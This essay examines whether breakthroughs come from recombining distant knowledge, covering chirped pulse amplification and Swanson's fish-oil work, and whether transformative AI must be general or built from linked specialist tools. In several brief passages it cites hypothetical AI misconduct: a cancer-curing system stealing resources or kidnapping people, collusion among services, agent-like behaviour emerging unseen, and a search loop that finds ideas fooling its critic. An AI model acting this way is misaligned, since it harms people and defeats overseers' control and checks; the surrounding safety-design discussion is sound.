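# Recombination of distant knowledge in scientific breakthroughs, and what it implies for general and specialised AI

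## What it means to recombine distant knowledge

In the study of science and invention, recombination means making something new by joining ideas, methods or parts that already exist. One example is chirped pulse amplification, a technique used in nearly every high-power ultrafast laser. By the 1970s, laser engineers had reached a limit because a pulse above a certain intensity damaged the material meant to amplify it. Radar engineers had been stretching microwave pulses before amplifying them since 1960. In 1985, Gérard Mourou and his doctoral student Donna Strickland, at the University of Rochester, did the same with light. They stretched a laser pulse, amplified it while it was long and weak, and then squeezed it short again. According to Physics Today's *Half of Nobel Prize in Physics honors the inventors of chirped pulse* (2018), the squeezed pulse carried about a million times its original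 energy. Surgeons now use such lasers to correct short sight.

Many researchers who study science think that breakthroughs typically use knowledge from an unusual source. If they are right, this raises the question of whether an AI must know many fields to make breakthroughs. The question matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes science and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Developers who think an AI needs this breadth have a reason to build one broad model, while those who don't could build many narrow models and put their effort into connecting them.

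### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of recombination comes from economics. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, Schumpeter (1934) defined development as the carrying out of "new combinations". He described production as combining materials and forces, so producing something else, or the same thing by another method, means combining them differently. He counted five cases: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of raw materials and a new organisation of an industry. He reserved the term for discontinuous changes, writing that however many mail coaches you add, "you will never get a railway thereby". The phrase may not have been entirely his, since *Schumpeter's New Combinations* (2012) traces the concept back to Marx.

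Schumpeter's 1934 text only partly supports the view, which later writers often credit to him, that new knowledge comes from rearranging old knowledge. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) credit him with it in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, when they review how researchers measure novelty. Schumpeter wrote about combining productive means such as labour, raw materials and tools, which an entrepreneur bids away from their existing uses with borrowed money. He noted that a new method of production need not rest on a new scientific discovery, and none of his five cases requires the parts to come from far apart.

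*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) explicitly moves from combining productive means to combining ideas. It presents a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from pairing old ones. Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. His other example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before one worked as a filament. A successful pairing becomes available for further pairings, as the light bulb did for the desk lamp and the headlight.

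Tsur and Zemel (2006) restate the mechanism in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*. A stock of A ideas allows A(A − 1)/2 pairs. If H new pairs become possible in a given year and research spending that year is R, each new pair has a probability π of turning into useful knowledge that depends on spending per pair, R/H. This probability is zero without spending and rises with R/H, with diminishing returns. The year therefore produces H × π(R/H) useful ideas. While new pairs are few, their number limits progress. Once there are very many, R/H is tiny and π is approximately k × R/H, where k is the slope of π at zero. H then cancels, leaving about k × R useful ideas, so output depends on research spending and no longer on how many combinations exist.

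An essay on such models, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, works through an example. It starts with 100 ideas, which give 4,950 pairs, and assumes that one pair in a hundred is any good. The first round of research then adds 49 ideas and the second adds 61. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but then the number of untested pairs jumps from 1.6 million in one period to 153 million in the next. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could have paid for 21 million tests in a year. This illustrates Weitzman's view that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to process ideas into usable form, much more than their capacity to generate them.

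The same arithmetic applies to science. Suppose that it contained 20,000 concepts, a modest figure given that the American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses. Each concept can pair with 19,999 others, and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice:

N(N − 1)/2 = 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 = 199,990,000

An ordinary computer can easily list these 200 million pairs, but a person thinking about each for one hour would need about 100,000 years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Testing them at $1 million each would cost $200 trillion, or more than nine years of American output at the 2020 level. There are about 1.3 trillion triples. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that if a combination can be any size, just 266 ideas yield around 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

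A system that can only generate combinations does the easy part of the work but not the important part, which is picking the few that deserve an experiment. Henri Poincaré thought the same of mathematics. "To invent, I have said, is to choose", he wrote, though he added that the sterile combinations never even enter the inventor's mind. Economists disagree about how difficult choosing is. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, models a search through combinations in which, on the essay's reading, sorting the possibilities takes no resources and only developing the promising ones does. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl assume instead that researchers get worse at sorting as the number of possibilities grows, and they doubt that any AI could escape this for good. On their assumption, better sorting would still speed up research for a while, perhaps a long while.

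This arithmetic does not account for the distance between ideas. In Tsur and Zemel's restatement, a pair's chance of success depends only on spending, so for the same spending two neighbouring ideas are as promising as two from distant fields. The pair count also weights all pairs equally. The claim that distant pairs matter more therefore needs separate evidence.

### Components and distance

Such evidence requires counting components, the units that a given study treats as being combined. These units vary considerably between studies. The ones Ke and colleagues list include the journals a paper cites, chemicals, keywords, concepts that software detects in the text, and patent subclasses.

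Most of these are stand-ins for ideas, but chemistry lets researchers study recombination more literally. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% put known groups together in a new way, while 13% introduced a group that no earlier drug in the data had contained. Recombination was the usual route, but not the more valuable one among drugs that reached clinical trials. Those with a new group drew a stronger stock-market response to their patents, and more citations from later patents, than the recombinations did. The result also depends on the unit counted. Counting therapeutic areas instead of functional groups would have shown no recombination, since every drug in the sample treats allergy.

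Distance means how rarely two components, or the fields they come from, have been used together before. Studies also differ in how they measure this. Some check only whether a pair has ever occurred before, while others count how often it has occurred, sometimes relative to what chance would predict. Two journals that have been cited together only twice in fifty years would be distant by the frequency measure, even though the first measure would count them as a familiar pair.

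The same discovery can therefore combine knowledge that is close by one measure and distant by another. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read the published literature and was the first to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's phenomenon, a disorder in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Research on dietary oils and research on circulation were close by discipline, since both belong to medicine, but they were about as far apart by citation as two literatures can be. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe such literatures as complementary but noninteractive, meaning that together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, yet they do not cite each other and no third article cites them both.

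The hypothesis had some merit. Physicians at Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, and published the trial as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Swanson reported their preliminary conclusion that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasm of blood vessels. Because the trial was small and its conclusion tentative, the case is better evidence that published research contains unnoticed connections than that fish oil is a good treatment.

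In the laser example, too, the distance depends on how it is measured. Radar and laser optics had separate engineers and equipment, which makes the borrowing look distant. In terms of physics it was a short step, since both kinds of pulse are electromagnetic waves and the main new difficulty was controlling the phases of much shorter wavelengths. "Distant" has no definite meaning without a specified measure, so two studies that seem to disagree about distant knowledge may only have used different measures.

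### Three claims that people run together

The argument from recombination to general AI usually arrives as one thought. It contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that breakthroughs join distant knowledge. Researchers can test this claim about the scientific record using papers and patents, but it could mean either that many breakthroughs join distant sources or that many distant combinations become breakthroughs. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 papers join distant sources, and that 50 of those 1,000 become breakthroughs, along with 50 of the other 9,000. Half of all breakthroughs then come from distant combinations, but 95% of distant combinations don't become breakthroughs. People who look back over famous discoveries see the first figure, but a scientist or AI system designer deciding what to try next faces the second.

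Individual cases can also be hard to score, because one invention can draw on both distant and nearby knowledge. Mourou's laser depended on an idea from radar and another from laser physics. In the early design, the optical fibre that stretched the pulses did not match the gratings that compressed them, so the pulses came out distorted. Mourou remembered that Oscar Martínez, a laser physicist in Buenos Aires, had reversed the effect of a pair of gratings by placing a telescope between them, so one pair could stretch the pulses and another could compress them. According to Physics Today, matched gratings were still part of the standard design thirty years later.

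Recombining distant knowledge involves a linking step, which means noticing that knowledge from two fields belongs together and putting it to joint use. One person does not have to do both, and research can be organised so that different people do each part. Swanson, working at a library school, noticed the link for fish oil, and physicians ran the trial. Even when one person does both, it is unclear how much that person has to know about each field. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, citing the Nobel Committee, traces the inspiration for the laser technique to a popular science article about radar. If that is right, noticing the link took deep knowledge of lasers but only as much knowledge of radar as a popular article provides, though Mourou may well have learned more radar engineering afterwards.

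The last claim is that an AI must be general to make such discoveries. A general system here is one AI model that is competent across many fields, as large language models are meant to be. A specialist system is an AI system trained for and competent in one field or task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Even if every human breakthrough had happened in one person's mind, it would not follow that an AI must be general. People read slowly, train for years and explain their work badly to outsiders, and programs that exchange data directly may not have those limits. The success of human teams is also weak evidence that connected specialist systems would do equally well, because human specialists share a language, schooling and a great deal of common sense, while a protein predictor and a weather model share none of these.

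Some people think a single system must hold both bodies of knowledge to link them, so transformative AI will have to be general. Others think specialist systems can hold the knowledge while people or software link it. A third group doubts that breakthroughs depend on recombining distant knowledge, because one can describe almost any discovery as a combination after the fact. If they are right, recombination is a poor guide to what kind of AI to build.

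## The case that one system must know many fields

People who think that transformative AI will have to be general seldom set out all their reasoning in one place. Pieced together from several writers, it runs in four steps:

1. Nobody can name the useful connection in advance.
2. Only someone who understands both sides of the connection can recognise it.
3. Splitting knowledge among specialists therefore hides the connection from all of them.
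4. So a system without breadth will miss the discoveries that matter most.

If a laser laboratory in 1980 had owned a thousand specialist AI systems, its laser system could have explained that intense pulses damage the amplifier, and its radar system could have explained how to stretch a pulse. But someone would still have had to think of asking the radar system about a laser problem. A thousand specialists form 499,500 pairs, and nothing in laser physics singles out this one. A single system expert in both fields might have noticed the similarity without anyone asking about radar.

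The steps of the argument show at most that specialists miss connections between fields. The conclusion also requires a separate claim, that the most valuable discoveries depend on such connections. The argument also makes breadth necessary for these discoveries but not sufficient, since a system could know every field and still miss the connections between them.

### Intelligence as work across domains

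Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering the future towards outcomes the system prefers, and it is efficient if it uses few resources. "Cross-domain" means that the system can do this in many kinds of environment, including unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky gave the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was not cross-domain because it could only play chess.

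The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that dividing a system's achievements by its resources makes little sense. He preferred to model output as a function of many inputs, and thought it hard to say which of them count as intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that output has no obvious measure when it is a hypothesis or a drug design, and that creative thinkers often eliminate the intermediate steps that such a model assumes. The case for general AI needs a measure of how much breadth adds to discovery, and neither of them offered one. The definition doesn't provide one either, because it only makes breadth part of the meaning of "intelligence", and a narrow program that found a cure for cancer would be just as valuable if nobody called it intelligent.

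Another commenter came closer to describing how crossing domains might work. You take a method that works in one domain, map that domain onto another, and use the mapping to apply the method there. Mourou and Strickland did roughly this when they applied radar's method to light. The commenter thought trying every possible mapping was hopeless, so the skill lies in finding good ones. He also noted that many mappings lose most of the detail and still work. If so, a system may need only a partial understanding of one of the two fields.

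Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, published on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat generality as a matter of degree that depends more on how much a system can learn than on how much it knows. They compare two people who have moved to a new town. One memorises the routes she needs, while the other studies a map and can then drive anywhere. They also concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

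Recombination depends on what a system already knows, as well as on how fast it can learn. A system that could learn radar in an afternoon would have no reason to do so while working on lasers. If nobody can name the useful connection in advance, the system must already know both fields when it encounters the problem, or at least know enough about the other field to look into it.

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* makes a separate argument, about depth in a single field. It describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world" and argues that an AI can't keep getting better at medicine without starting to reason about that world. On this view, developers who try to build an ever stronger specialist will end up with a generalist.

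MIRI expects great things of general intelligence, but in the same note it concedes that a fairly narrow system could make major discoveries. It imagines a weak AI that reads medical papers and extracts only the medical facts, in a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learned as little as possible about people, programming or itself. MIRI considers the project extremely dangerous and opposes attempting it, but thinks such a system might cure cancer and many diseases of ageing before it showed any warning signs. The system would be narrow mainly in what it knows, since MIRI expects it to need reasonably general abilities to predict and plan.

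There is also an engineering reason for breadth. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, reports that strong narrow models are hard to build. One reason is that the training data has a hierarchical structure. If advanced skills rest on simpler ones, a model trained only on an advanced skill may never acquire it. The other reason is that a neural network spreads each skill across many of its parts. But in controlled experiments, the researchers had some success with pruning, which means deleting parts of a broad network while keeping the skill they wanted. Breadth might therefore be necessary only during training, before scientists use the system.

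### Patel's question to Amodei

Large language models posed a problem for this argument, because they had broad knowledge but didn't seem to make discoveries. In August 2023 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel said that models had memorised nearly everything people know, and asked why they had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom, and would see a cure.

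Amodei agreed that the models had made no big discoveries, but said they showed ordinary creativity and drew the kind of connections an ordinary person would. His main explanation for the lack of discoveries was that the models' skill was still too low, and he expected larger models to fix this. Patel argued that such vast knowledge should already have made up for modest skill, and Amodei replied, "I don't really have an answer". He suggested that a discovery might take both the connections and a fairly high level of skill. He also thought the balance differed between sciences, because physics rewards thinking until you arrive at a formula, while biology is so complicated that you have to know a great many things. He judged the models to be "just on the cusp" of putting their knowledge together.

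The question's premise that models make no such connections is out of date after results from 2026, including an AI proof that applied number theory to geometry. The earlier failure is still informative because it showed that a system can have both pieces of knowledge for years without connecting them. Breadth alone was therefore not enough, but the failure did not show that breadth was unnecessary, which is the point in dispute.

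In 2023 the economist Alex Tabarrok joked that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure of this in February 2025, when he repeated Patel's question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* and wrote that Patel had heard no good answers.

Patel raised it again that year in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, with the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. He gave the example of a man who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain much as a migraine does. The man was Swanson, who had earlier proposed fish oil for Raynaud's phenomenon.

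Alexander answered that people can't do this reliably either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", yet hardly anyone notices that they share a root until they read it in an etymological dictionary, and then it seems obvious. Psychologists have found something similar in experiments on analogy. Patel replied with the example of David Anthony, author of *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. Anthony saw that languages across India and Europe share words for wheels and carts, inventions only about 6,000 years old, and inferred that the languages descend from those of a single people. Genetic evidence later supported him. Alexander thought Anthony had succeeded mainly through years of thought, good rules of thumb and some luck, rather than by having all the facts in memory.

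Kokotajlo's simpler explanation was that developers had not trained models to make connections. Training a model to predict text rarely rewards it for noticing that two distant facts belong together. He also thought that no one had tried very hard to build software that would make a model look for such connections. Patel said that Google DeepMind had tried, and that if a training environment for scientific discovery is so hard to build, perhaps people should expect slower progress.

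If Kokotajlo was right, models lacked practice at making connections, and a developer could in principle train a narrow program to do that. Patel drew a conclusion more favourable to general AI. If models failed only because they lacked general intelligence, then once they had it, they could apply it to everything they had memorised and make connections that no person could, since nobody can read that much. On this reasoning, the first general systems would transform science almost at once. Kokotajlo accepted that his forecast had largely left this out and might therefore be too cautious.

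Amodei describes what AI companies are building as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase discussed again in his 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The phrase only partly fits the case for breadth. Such a country could consist of identical copies of one general model, but real countries get their results from people who know different things and talk to each other.

### Branwen's daydreaming loop

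*LLM Daydreaming* (2025), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the most detailed answer to Patel. Branwen thought language models lacked two things that human researchers have. First, they did not learn from experience, because developers stopped updating them after training. He thought this mattered because he knew of no one with severe amnesia who had produced a major new idea. Second, they thought only when prompted, whereas people's minds wander and occasionally make an unexpected connection to something they learned long ago.

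He proposed to imitate this with a background process, and described how it could work:

- A program draws two pieces of information at random from a large store.
- A language model, the generator, looks for a link between them that isn't obvious. It might ask whether the two are analogous, for instance, or whether they pose the same problem in different fields.
- Another model, the critic, scores the resulting idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
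- The program adds ideas with high scores to the store, where it can draw them again and pair them with something else.

The last step lets the process reach combinations of three or more facts without searching for them directly. If A and B make a useful idea, the program stores that idea and may later pair it with C. The scheme relies on the assumption that judging an idea is easier than having it, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one.

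Branwen argues that the program should draw broadly from the store because the most valuable connections may be the ones that look least relevant beforehand. A user would prefer to pay only for ideas about his own problem, but narrowing the search that way could discard those connections. For the same reason, Branwen expected such ideas to be hard for competitors to copy, since they can collect a model's answers to questions but "you don't know what to ask about".

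Nearly all the pairs will be useless, so the process is expensive. Branwen guesses from the human example that the background search might cost 20 times as much as the useful work, and calls this an upper bound. He gives no derivation for this very rough figure, and in the same passage he suggests that a good solution could cost about 100 times as much as the model's ordinary work. He expects few users to pay so much for an occasional insight. Companies might instead run the search themselves and use the results to train cheaper models.

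Testing ideas may cost more than generating and judging them. If a model can generate and judge one idea for a cent, going through all 200 million pairs of concepts in the earlier example would cost $2 million, which is little for a large company. Suppose that 1,000 of the pairs are valuable, and that the critic approves all of these and one in every thousand of the others. It would approve about 201,000 ideas, of which only about one in 200 would be valuable. Testing them all at $1 million each would cost about $200 billion.

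The proposal therefore depends on an extremely accurate critic. Branwen saw part of this difficulty and called the search "dangerously self-adversarial", since a process that keeps whatever scores well will also find ideas that merely fool the critic. He wondered whether something more reliable should check each idea before the program stores it. He presented the loop as an illustration of the kind of answer he meant, and reported no experiment with it.

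### Whether recognition needs joint understanding

The argument for breadth depends most on the premise that only someone who understands both fields can recognise a connection between them. Without that premise, it would matter little that no one can name the connection in advance, because a program could pair specialists one after another until a pair found it. In Branwen's loop, drawing two facts at random takes no understanding. Breadth is needed only to develop and judge the idea, and perhaps not even for that, if two specialists could each check their own half and a simple program could compare their verdicts.

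The premise that only a system that understands both fields can find connections between them is too strong if taken literally. Yudkowsky himself counted evolution as an optimiser that works across domains, and evolution does so without understanding anything, by running millions of real trials. Defenders of breadth can make the more modest claim that finding connections without joint understanding is possible but far too slow and expensive to matter. They would also have to say how much understanding is needed, since a slight acquaintance with radar may have been enough in Mourou's case.

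The premise would be refuted if a set of specialist systems, none of them competent in both fields, found a connection between distant fields that nobody had told them to look for, and the connection held up in an experiment or a proof. Whatever linked the specialists would also have to be narrow, such as a program that matches terms or numbers, because a general language model or a widely read scientist would supply the joint understanding that the test is meant to exclude. A single clear case would disprove the claim that joint understanding is necessary. To disprove the more modest claim about cost, linked specialists would have to succeed repeatedly, on the same problems as a general system and for about the same money.

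## The case that specialist tools can be linked instead

Critics of the case for breadth can accept that knowledge from distant fields must be combined, but argue that people or software could do this by linking specialist AI systems rather than relying on one model. Most advocates of linking specialist systems care about safety as well as discovery. They prefer these systems because developers can test them more thoroughly, and because a system that does one job has less scope to act outside it.

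### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating languages or designing aerospace parts. He calls the end point comprehensive AI services, meaning a collection that can do any task people want, including building a new service when no existing one fits. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, but no single system in it would need to.

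A translation program turns one text into another and then stops. Testers can run it on thousands of texts and compare the results with good translations, which is much harder to do for a system meant to handle any request. Drexler adds that engineers can test a component on its own and reuse it once it has proved reliable. They can also have several independent systems propose answers and criticise each other's, and he thinks collusion would be harder if the systems were more numerous and varied.

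Developers can limit what a system can do by restricting the information it learns from, its size and how long it retains anything. Drexler also expects training to help. If developers reward a system for doing a bounded task well and efficiently, training tends to remove any effort it spends on other things. He concludes that well-optimised components will have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

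This is a problem for discovery, because Branwen thought daydreaming brought distant ideas together. If Drexler is right about what training removes, specialist systems won't find connections by accident while doing something else, so someone has to assign the search to a person or another system as a separate task.

Drexler applies his scheme to medicine. Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one system, since even a diagnostic test draws on many areas of competence. He would have separate systems develop techniques, run experiments, model biology and review rival proposals, with people overseeing investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. He explains how to divide up an existing research project,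 but says less about how anyone would notice that a finding in one project mattered to another.

He also argued that specialisation is more efficient, because an organic chemist and a financial manager can learn their jobs in parallel without knowing much about each other's. In 2019 he found it difficult to imagine what one system generalising across all human knowledge "could even mean". That doubt now looks weak, since developers sell single language models that work on chemistry, law and computer code. General systems are clearly possible, so the case for linked specialists has to rest on safety, cost or quality.

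### People as the link

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would leave the linking to scientists. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. His alternative, described in the chapter *Engineering the future*, is "tool AI", which never combines autonomy, generality and high capability to a high degree. A tool can have one of these properties, or two if its developers take great care. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable but can only play Go.

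Aguirre argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because we already have human ones. He would give physicists, biologists and chemists powerful tools and let them decide what to do with the results. By his figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the language model GPT-4. The comparison supports the claim that a narrow system can supply depth with little computation, at least where the problem is well defined and the data are good, but it doesn't address who would notice connections between fields.

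Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive if people relied on linked specialist tools, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is acceptable because people can build a general system later, once they know how to make it safe, whereas a catastrophe caused by rushing might be permanent. Drexler goes further and believes that linked services would sacrifice neither efficiency nor generality. Evidence that general systems make discoveries faster would therefore count against Drexler's view, but not against most of Aguirre's argument.

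Aguirre was still arguing for purpose-built tools under human control in May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. His colleague Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, argues in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. This is a reason to doubt that a general system would be so much faster. If she is right, finding more connections would help less than either side expects, whether a general system or linked specialist tools found them. Both contributed to a Foresight Institute project that includes a scenario in which tool-like systems provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

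Economists have reached a similar position without starting from safety. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool that helps scientists search through combinations, and they examine where it helps at each stage of research. They regard AlphaFold and similar design aids as strong, and the effects of tools that generate research questions as subtler. Noticing that two fields belong together is closer to finding a question than to designing a molecule, so people would be linking fields at a stage where their tools help less obviously.

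If scientists are to link specialist tools themselves, they also need to read outside their own fields, and better tools may lead them to do less of this. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in Nature of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. These are correlations, and a narrower range of topics doesn't prove that scientists made fewer distant connections, but the study gives some reason to worry that better tools will keep scientists more within their own fields.

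### Software as the link

In the other version, a program decides which specialist system should work on a problem and passes the results along. Drexler proposes doing this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an item so that similar items get similar lists. Every service would have an embedding, and a program would compute one for each new task and send the task to the services with the closest embeddings. If no service were close enough, other systems would try to build one.

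A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, a program multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for how much an item concerns pulses too strong for their amplifier and one for how much it concerns light. Let a radar-pulse service sit at (1, 0), a lens-design service at (0, 1) and Mourou's laser problem at (0.8, 0.6). The laser problem then scores 0.8 with radar and 0.6 with lenses, so the program sends it to radar. If the network had instead given more weight to the field than to the difficulty, the scores might be 0.28 with radar and 0.96 with lenses, and the program would send the problem to the lens designers and miss the link to radar.

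Searching the space is easy. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds, which the online retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. Learning positions that put the laser problem near radar is harder. Drexler suggests training the positions of tasks and services together, but a network could hardly learn that these two belong near each other without material from both fields.

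As evidence that such delegation works, he cites a translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks specialised during training, without anyone assigning them roles. However, the developers trained them and the managing component as one system, so the example is weak evidence about specialists built separately by different teams. Separately built specialists would also have to share what they have learned through an interface, such as text or numbers, that might not carry all of it.

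Aguirre also accepts linking by software, provided that people can follow it. In his composite systems, some components might be black boxes, but none would come close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. He notes that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in forms that are harder for people to understand, but says that human understanding should take priority. He also concedes that modular systems may need more engineering than a single large network, which is one reason he wants legal limits on computation. Without such limits, developers might build the single network because it was easier.

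### Swanson's method

Swanson's work on fish oil is the founding example of linking specialist knowledge without expertise in either specialty. His method, later known as literature-based discovery, starts with one set of articles reporting that A affects B and a separate set reporting that B affects C. If no article connects A with C, the possible effect of A on C is a new hypothesis, even though both steps towards it are already in print.

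In the 1986 case, A was dietary fish oil, B was mainly the viscosity of blood (how thick it is), and C was Raynaud's. Swanson compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The fish oil articles reported that it makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The Raynaud's articles reported that many patients had unusually viscous blood, which flows poorly through narrowed vessels.

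The later clinical test gave the idea modest support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, physicians timed how long patients were exposed to cold before blood stopped flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. Among them, the physicians could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil.

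The trial supports Swanson's method less than he suggested in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), where he presented it as support for both the method and fish oil. The trial's abstract reports blood flow and blood pressure in the fingers but not viscosity, so fish oil might have worked other than by changing viscosity. One success also can't show how often such hypotheses fail.

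Swanson's second case, published in 1988, listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. For example, doctors used drugs that block calcium channels to prevent migraine, and physiologists knew that magnesium blocks these channels too. Other researchers had found that low magnesium makes the brain more prone to spreading depression, a slow wave of disrupted electrical activity that many neurologists associate with migraine. Any one of these connections could be a coincidence. Eleven are more persuasive, but less so than eleven independent connections would be, because several involve the same blood vessels.

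Trials of magnesium for migraine have given mixed results. In 1996, one placebo-controlled trial with 81 patients found that magnesium made attacks less frequent, while another with 69 patients found no benefit. The method is only meant to produce hypotheses worth testing, as it did here.

### Why most links are false

Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, a neuroscientist, later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with the search. A user chooses two topics, and the program lists words and phrases that occur in the titles of articles on each topic. The user then decides which suggest a real connection. A broader search starts from one disease and looks for any substance that shares intermediate terms with it.

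Such a search produces far too many candidates. Suppose 300 intermediate terms occur in articles on Raynaud's, and each also occurs in articles on 400 substances. That makes 120,000 chains. If they were spread over 20,000 substances, the average substance would have six chains leading to Raynaud's, nearly all worthless.

Some of these chains are false because a word has two meanings. Articles on Raynaud's often mention "cold" in the sense of low temperature, while articles on vitamin C use it for the common cold. Others get the direction of an effect wrong. A substance that makes blood more viscous is linked to Raynaud's by the term "blood viscosity", as fish oil is, but would probably make patients worse. A chain can also fail when both of its links are true, because A may change B only slightly, or only in people who don't have C.

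Programs therefore drop very common words and may keep only certain kinds of term, such as physiological processes. They can then rank substances by how many different terms connect them to the disease. This favours substances that appear in many papers, so a better ranking compares the number of connecting terms with the number expected by chance. Suppose that 60 terms connect calcium to Raynaud's, where 50 would be expected by chance, and 12 terms connect fish oil to it, where 3 would be expected. Fish oil should rank higher, because it has four times as many connections as expected, while calcium has only 1.2 times as many.

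Researchers can test a ranking of term pairs by running it on articles published before a certain year and checking whether its top pairs appear together in later ones. This test is convenient, but it counts a pair as a success even if the later article reports no effect, and it rewards pairs that researchers were about to try anyway. It would also count a truly neglected connection, which is what Swanson was looking for, as an error until an article mentioned both terms.

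### Does the linker have to be general?

The obvious objection is that all these schemes rely on a generalist. Swanson read both sets of articles himself, so his discovery is consistent with the premise that recognising a connection takes some understanding of both fields. Arrowsmith could match words without understanding them, but it needed a user who could tell one meaning of "cold" from another. Drexler's matching program needs an embedding that reflects how problems in different fields resemble each other, and any network that learns those resemblances has become broad.

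Aguirre's proposal largely avoids the objection. He can accept that linking tools takes a general mind, because the scientists who link them have one, and still deny that an AI needs one. The objection is more serious when software does the linking, because no person provides the breadth.

One reply is that the linker's knowledge can be broad but shallow. Swanson did not need a physician's training to see that a food that thins the blood might help people whose blood is too thick. Drexler similarly argues that, in organisations, the knowledge needed to coordinate specialists overlaps only partly with what the specialists know. The linker would suggest connections, and systems or people with deeper knowledge would check them.

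How well this works depends on where the connection lies. Fish oil's effect on the blood was a main result that anyone skimming the articles would have seen. But if the key similarity lies in the middle of a proof, or in a detail of an instrument that no abstract mentions, a shallow linker will miss it and the specialists will never get to check it. We can't tell from Swanson's cases how common such hidden connections are, because his method finds only those that are easy to see.

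The other reply allows the linker broad knowledge but no power to act. Drexler again uses the example of translation. A translator would benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it only turns one text into another. A linker could likewise read all of science and produce only a ranked list of pairs for people to consider. This reply no longer requires every component to have narrow knowledge, only a narrow task. Aguirre takes a similar position when he suggests that developers might use half their computation on a general model and half on training it to superhuman skill in a few tasks.

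Safety then depends on keeping the linker's job narrow, which Aguirre and Drexler both admit may be difficult. Aguirre warns that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that unwanted agent-like behaviour might arise from the interactions between services. For example, a laboratory could stop reviewing the linker's list and connect the linker to a program that orders experiments. The combined system could then act on its own suggestions, even though nobody had changed the linker.

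## The case that recombination describes discovery without explaining it

The argument for general AI and the argument for linked specialists both assume that breakthroughs come from joining distant knowledge. Sceptics question that assumption. They accept that recombination can describe famous discoveries, but they think it can describe almost any idea, including bad ones. If so, calling a discovery a recombination doesn't explain why it succeeded.

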